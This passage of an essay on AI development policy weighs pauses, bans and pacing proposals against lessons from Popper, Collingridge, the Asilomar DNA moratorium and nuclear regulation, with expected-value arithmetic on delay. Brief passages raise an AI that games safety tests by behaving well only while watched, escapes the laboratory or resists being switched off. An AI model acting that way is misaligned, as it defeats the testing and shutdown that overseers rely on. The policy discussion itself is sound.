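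Deutsch could appeal to this exception. If civilization will perish without a rapid growth of knowledge, building AGI is an attempt to prevent a supreme evil, not just to make life better. Jonas could answer that a nation facing destruction knows who is attacking it and roughly when. Deutsch has good evidence that ignorance destroyed earlier civilizations, but he hasn't identified a danger that will destroy this one unless people build AGI within the next few years. Without such a danger, the exception might justify building AGI eventually, but not hurrying to build it.

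### Keeping a technology correctable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from Popper's argument. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have limited cars, but nobody had seen the smog and traffic they would cause. By 1960 people had seen both, but they had already built suburbs that depended on cars.

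Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve this. Drawing on Popper's view that all knowledge is fallible, he advised people to choose technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct. To follow this advice, a regulator needs to know how hard a decision would be to undo, which is much easier to judge than all the harm it might do. The regulator can see, without predicting any future discovery, that a company can switch off a model running on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Similarly, a hospital that has let go of all the doctors who can work without an AI system may have to keep using the system even after finding faults in it.

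The same test counts against a superintelligence that could resist being switched off, however useful it was. It also applies to restrictions. If a law closes laboratories and scatters their researchers, the government can repeal it in a day but may need ten years to rebuild the laboratories and their teams.

### What waiting can't undo

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging, which a superintelligence might cure. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would lead to up to 62 million preventable deaths, which could not be undone if people later decided that the delay was a mistake.

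He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A brief moratorium might become permanent. If governments paused too early, people might conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Civilian research might move into secret military programs. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended and people had no experience with the stages in between.

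Enforcing a ban on advanced AI could make mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. At first, inspectors might only need to visit large data centers. But if algorithms kept improving until someone could run a dangerous system on a home computer, governments would have to watch those too. A state with that much power over research could also stop people from criticizing the ban. That could make it harder to remove bad rulers without violence, and Popper valued democracy largely because it lets people do this.

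A badly designed ban could be very hard to reverse, but not every ban would be. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without turning the countries they inspect into dictatorships. People living under a mistaken ban could also argue about it, evade it or overthrow the government that imposed it, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. This is a good reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but it doesn't justify accepting a ban of any kind on the slightest suspicion of danger.

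### A pause that ended and an industry that stalled

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them, or adding DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The bacterium that most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might escape and spread.

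About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. They called for stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and scientists also bred strains of *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in June 1976 and began relaxing them in 1979. In 1978 scientists used altered bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

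Scientists learned fairly little about the danger from the pause itself, and more from the research they did under containment afterwards. In one test, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* inside a maximum-security laboratory, gave the bacteria to mice, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were much less dangerous than the virus itself. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret the moratorium. But it delayed the work only briefly, and it gave scientists time to agree on safeguards for the experiments that later showed they had worried too much.

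People often cite nuclear power as the opposite case. American rules multiplied in the 1970s, and regulators often required changes to plants already under construction. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, regulators added more requirements, and they approved no new reactor construction until 2012, when they licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. By then the industry had lost much of its experience. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

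Regulation was only one of the causes. American utilities had begun canceling reactors well before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. France also regulated its reactors, but its state-owned utility built standard designs in large numbers, and by 1990 the country got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

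Still, the lost progress mattered, because more reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths by 2009, mainly by replacing coal. But nobody holds a nuclear regulator responsible for deaths from coal smoke, whereas an accident can end the regulator's career. Regulators could therefore be too strict for decades without getting the feedback that would make them correct the mistake.

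The DNA moratorium worked better partly because the people who imposed it wanted to resume their research. They had also named the experiments they were worried about and called for a meeting to decide what to do next. But only a few laboratories could do the research in 1974, and hardly any had investors to satisfy. AI companies are in a very different position. And because the danger turned out to be small, we don't know how well the safeguards would have worked against a large one.

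### What a year's wait is worth

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and he criticizes those who picture building it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Waiting makes sense only if he is right and waiting lowers the risk enough.

Suppose people could build AGI today with a 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe. If success scores 1 and catastrophe scores 0, building now scores 0.90 on average. Waiting a year carries a 0.5% risk of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, and costs 0.005 in lost benefits. If the risk from AI after a year is *r*, then waiting scores

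0.995 × (1 − *r*) − 0.005.

If researchers cut the risk to 8% during the year, waiting scores 0.910 and is the better choice. If they cut it only to 9.5%, waiting scores 0.895 and going ahead immediately would have been better. The two options are equal when *r* is about 9.05%, so researchers must remove nearly a tenth of the danger during the year for waiting to be worthwhile.

Popper's argument applies to *r*, because nobody can know what researchers will learn in the next twelve months. But people don't need to know *r* exactly to make a sensible choice. If 8% and 9.5% are the only possibilities and equally likely, waiting scores 0.903, slightly more than building now. Waiting scores higher as long as the chance of the better result is above about 30%. Deutsch would object that nobody has a basis for that 30% either. People can at least ask which experiments researchers are ready to run,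 and whether the previous year's work made any difference.

A 0.5% annual risk from other catastrophes is high. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, and more than half of that comes from AI. If the annual background risk is only 0.1%, researchers only need to cut the AI risk to about 9.4% for the wait to be worthwhile.

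The calculation also depends on everybody waiting. A company that waits alone could raise the overall risk even if it uses the time well. Suppose one careful developer waits and reduces its own risk to 8%, but there is a 20% chance that a careless rival builds AGI first, with a risk of 20%. The average risk from AI is then 10.4%, which is higher than if the careful developer had gone ahead.

### Bostrom's patient

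Bostrom's paper deals with the same choice, but he counts only the interests of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a risky operation. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured aging, they might live about 1,400 years, because they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now. If the alternative is never building it, launching at once gives people more expected years whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

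The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, which suggests that expected years of life aren't all that matters. Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead*, calling the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent".

Bostrom's results are more moderate when people can choose the launch date. He assumes that safety research gradually reduces the danger while people go on dying of other causes. The delays are longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the danger too little to be worth the deaths. So pessimism about alignment research isn't automatically a reason to wait longer, unless the danger is so great that people should never launch.

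He also thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have a system ready to launch but before they launch it, because they can then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Deutsch might like this answer to the starship comparison, since people would do most of the safety research when they have a starship to study.

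In one version, Bostrom adds safety tests. Before testing, the danger is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A system with danger *r* fails a test with probability *r*. If the system itself stays the same, a single pass lowers the average danger to about 20%, while a failure raises it to about 80%. People should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to the results, rather than fix a launch date. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them.

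Yudkowsky would say that this assumes too much. If a dangerous system recognizes a test and behaves well until it is over, people learn very little when it passes. If every system passed regardless of its danger, the average would still be 50% afterwards. People could hardly study a system safely before launch if it could escape from the laboratory. Bostrom's plan needs a period in which the system is capable enough for researchers to learn what they need from it but not capable enough to defeat them, and nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last.

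His values also affect the answer. He leaves out people who haven't been born. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If waiting a year carries that risk, researchers would have to cut the 10% risk from AI to about 7.7% in that time to make the wait worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept a much smaller improvement, because a year's delay would harm those generations far less than extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger ones. The person who decides when to launch may therefore accept more risk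 than is good for everyone else.

### Three proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people have now signed the statement. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord said he thought that such a ban and a treaty on superintelligence between the United States and China were both possible.

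The prohibition would guard against the mistake that is hardest to correct, and it would leave people free to learn from weaker systems. It could in principle be reversed, but this might be very difficult because scientists would have to agree about the safety of something nobody was allowed to build. Deutsch would have another reason to dislike requiring agreement. He told Walker that it is authoritarian to treat agreement as the aim of a discussion, since people can learn a lot from arguing even if they never agree.

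Popper's philosophy of science suggests a better condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that scientists testing a theory should state in advance which results would count as refuting it. Governments could likewise state in advance which experimental results would lead them to relax or extend a ban. Otherwise its supporters and opponents could always disagree about whether the evidence was good enough to relax it.

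The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is more modest. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171.

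This proposal is the vaguest, but also the easiest to reverse, because a government doesn't have to use the tools it has, but without them it can't slow the companies down when it needs to. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause, since a government could let development speed up when security is good and slow it down when it isn't. But he says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one first. Tools for monitoring AI development could also become part of the control apparatus that Bostrom fears, so it matters who can inspect what, and who can take that power away.

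Amodei's plan is more specific. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security researchers at the company may use the new model during the wait. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

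This is close to piecemeal engineering. Each delay ends on its own, and people can compare what they learned with what they gave up by waiting. During the longer delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is some evidence that a company can use a delay well, though finding a flaw in a computer system is much easier than finding out whether a model has the right goals. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's own models found many of the issues, so a developer that stopped using its best models altogether might learn less from a delay.

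The waits may be too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock calculated their effect using a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

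With the numbers in the earlier example, a delay of 126 days would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to about 9.7%. Researchers might well manage that. But a policy can be worthwhile and still leave most of the danger in place. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed this to 85, and he thinks stopping is the only sensible choice. If the edge is as close as he fears, he is right, because a driver can't learn from going over it. If the car is also carrying a patient who will die without treatment, as Bostrom thinks, stopping is dangerous too, and the driver should at least find out how far ahead he can see.

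A voluntary wait is also easy to reverse for the wrong reasons. Parekh reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if a rival caught up or its investors lost patience. A law would make the steps harder to drop and would bind rivals too. To avoid the mistake made with nuclear power, the law could require regulators to publish what companies learned during each wait and what was lost by waiting, and to lengthen or shorten the next wait accordingly.
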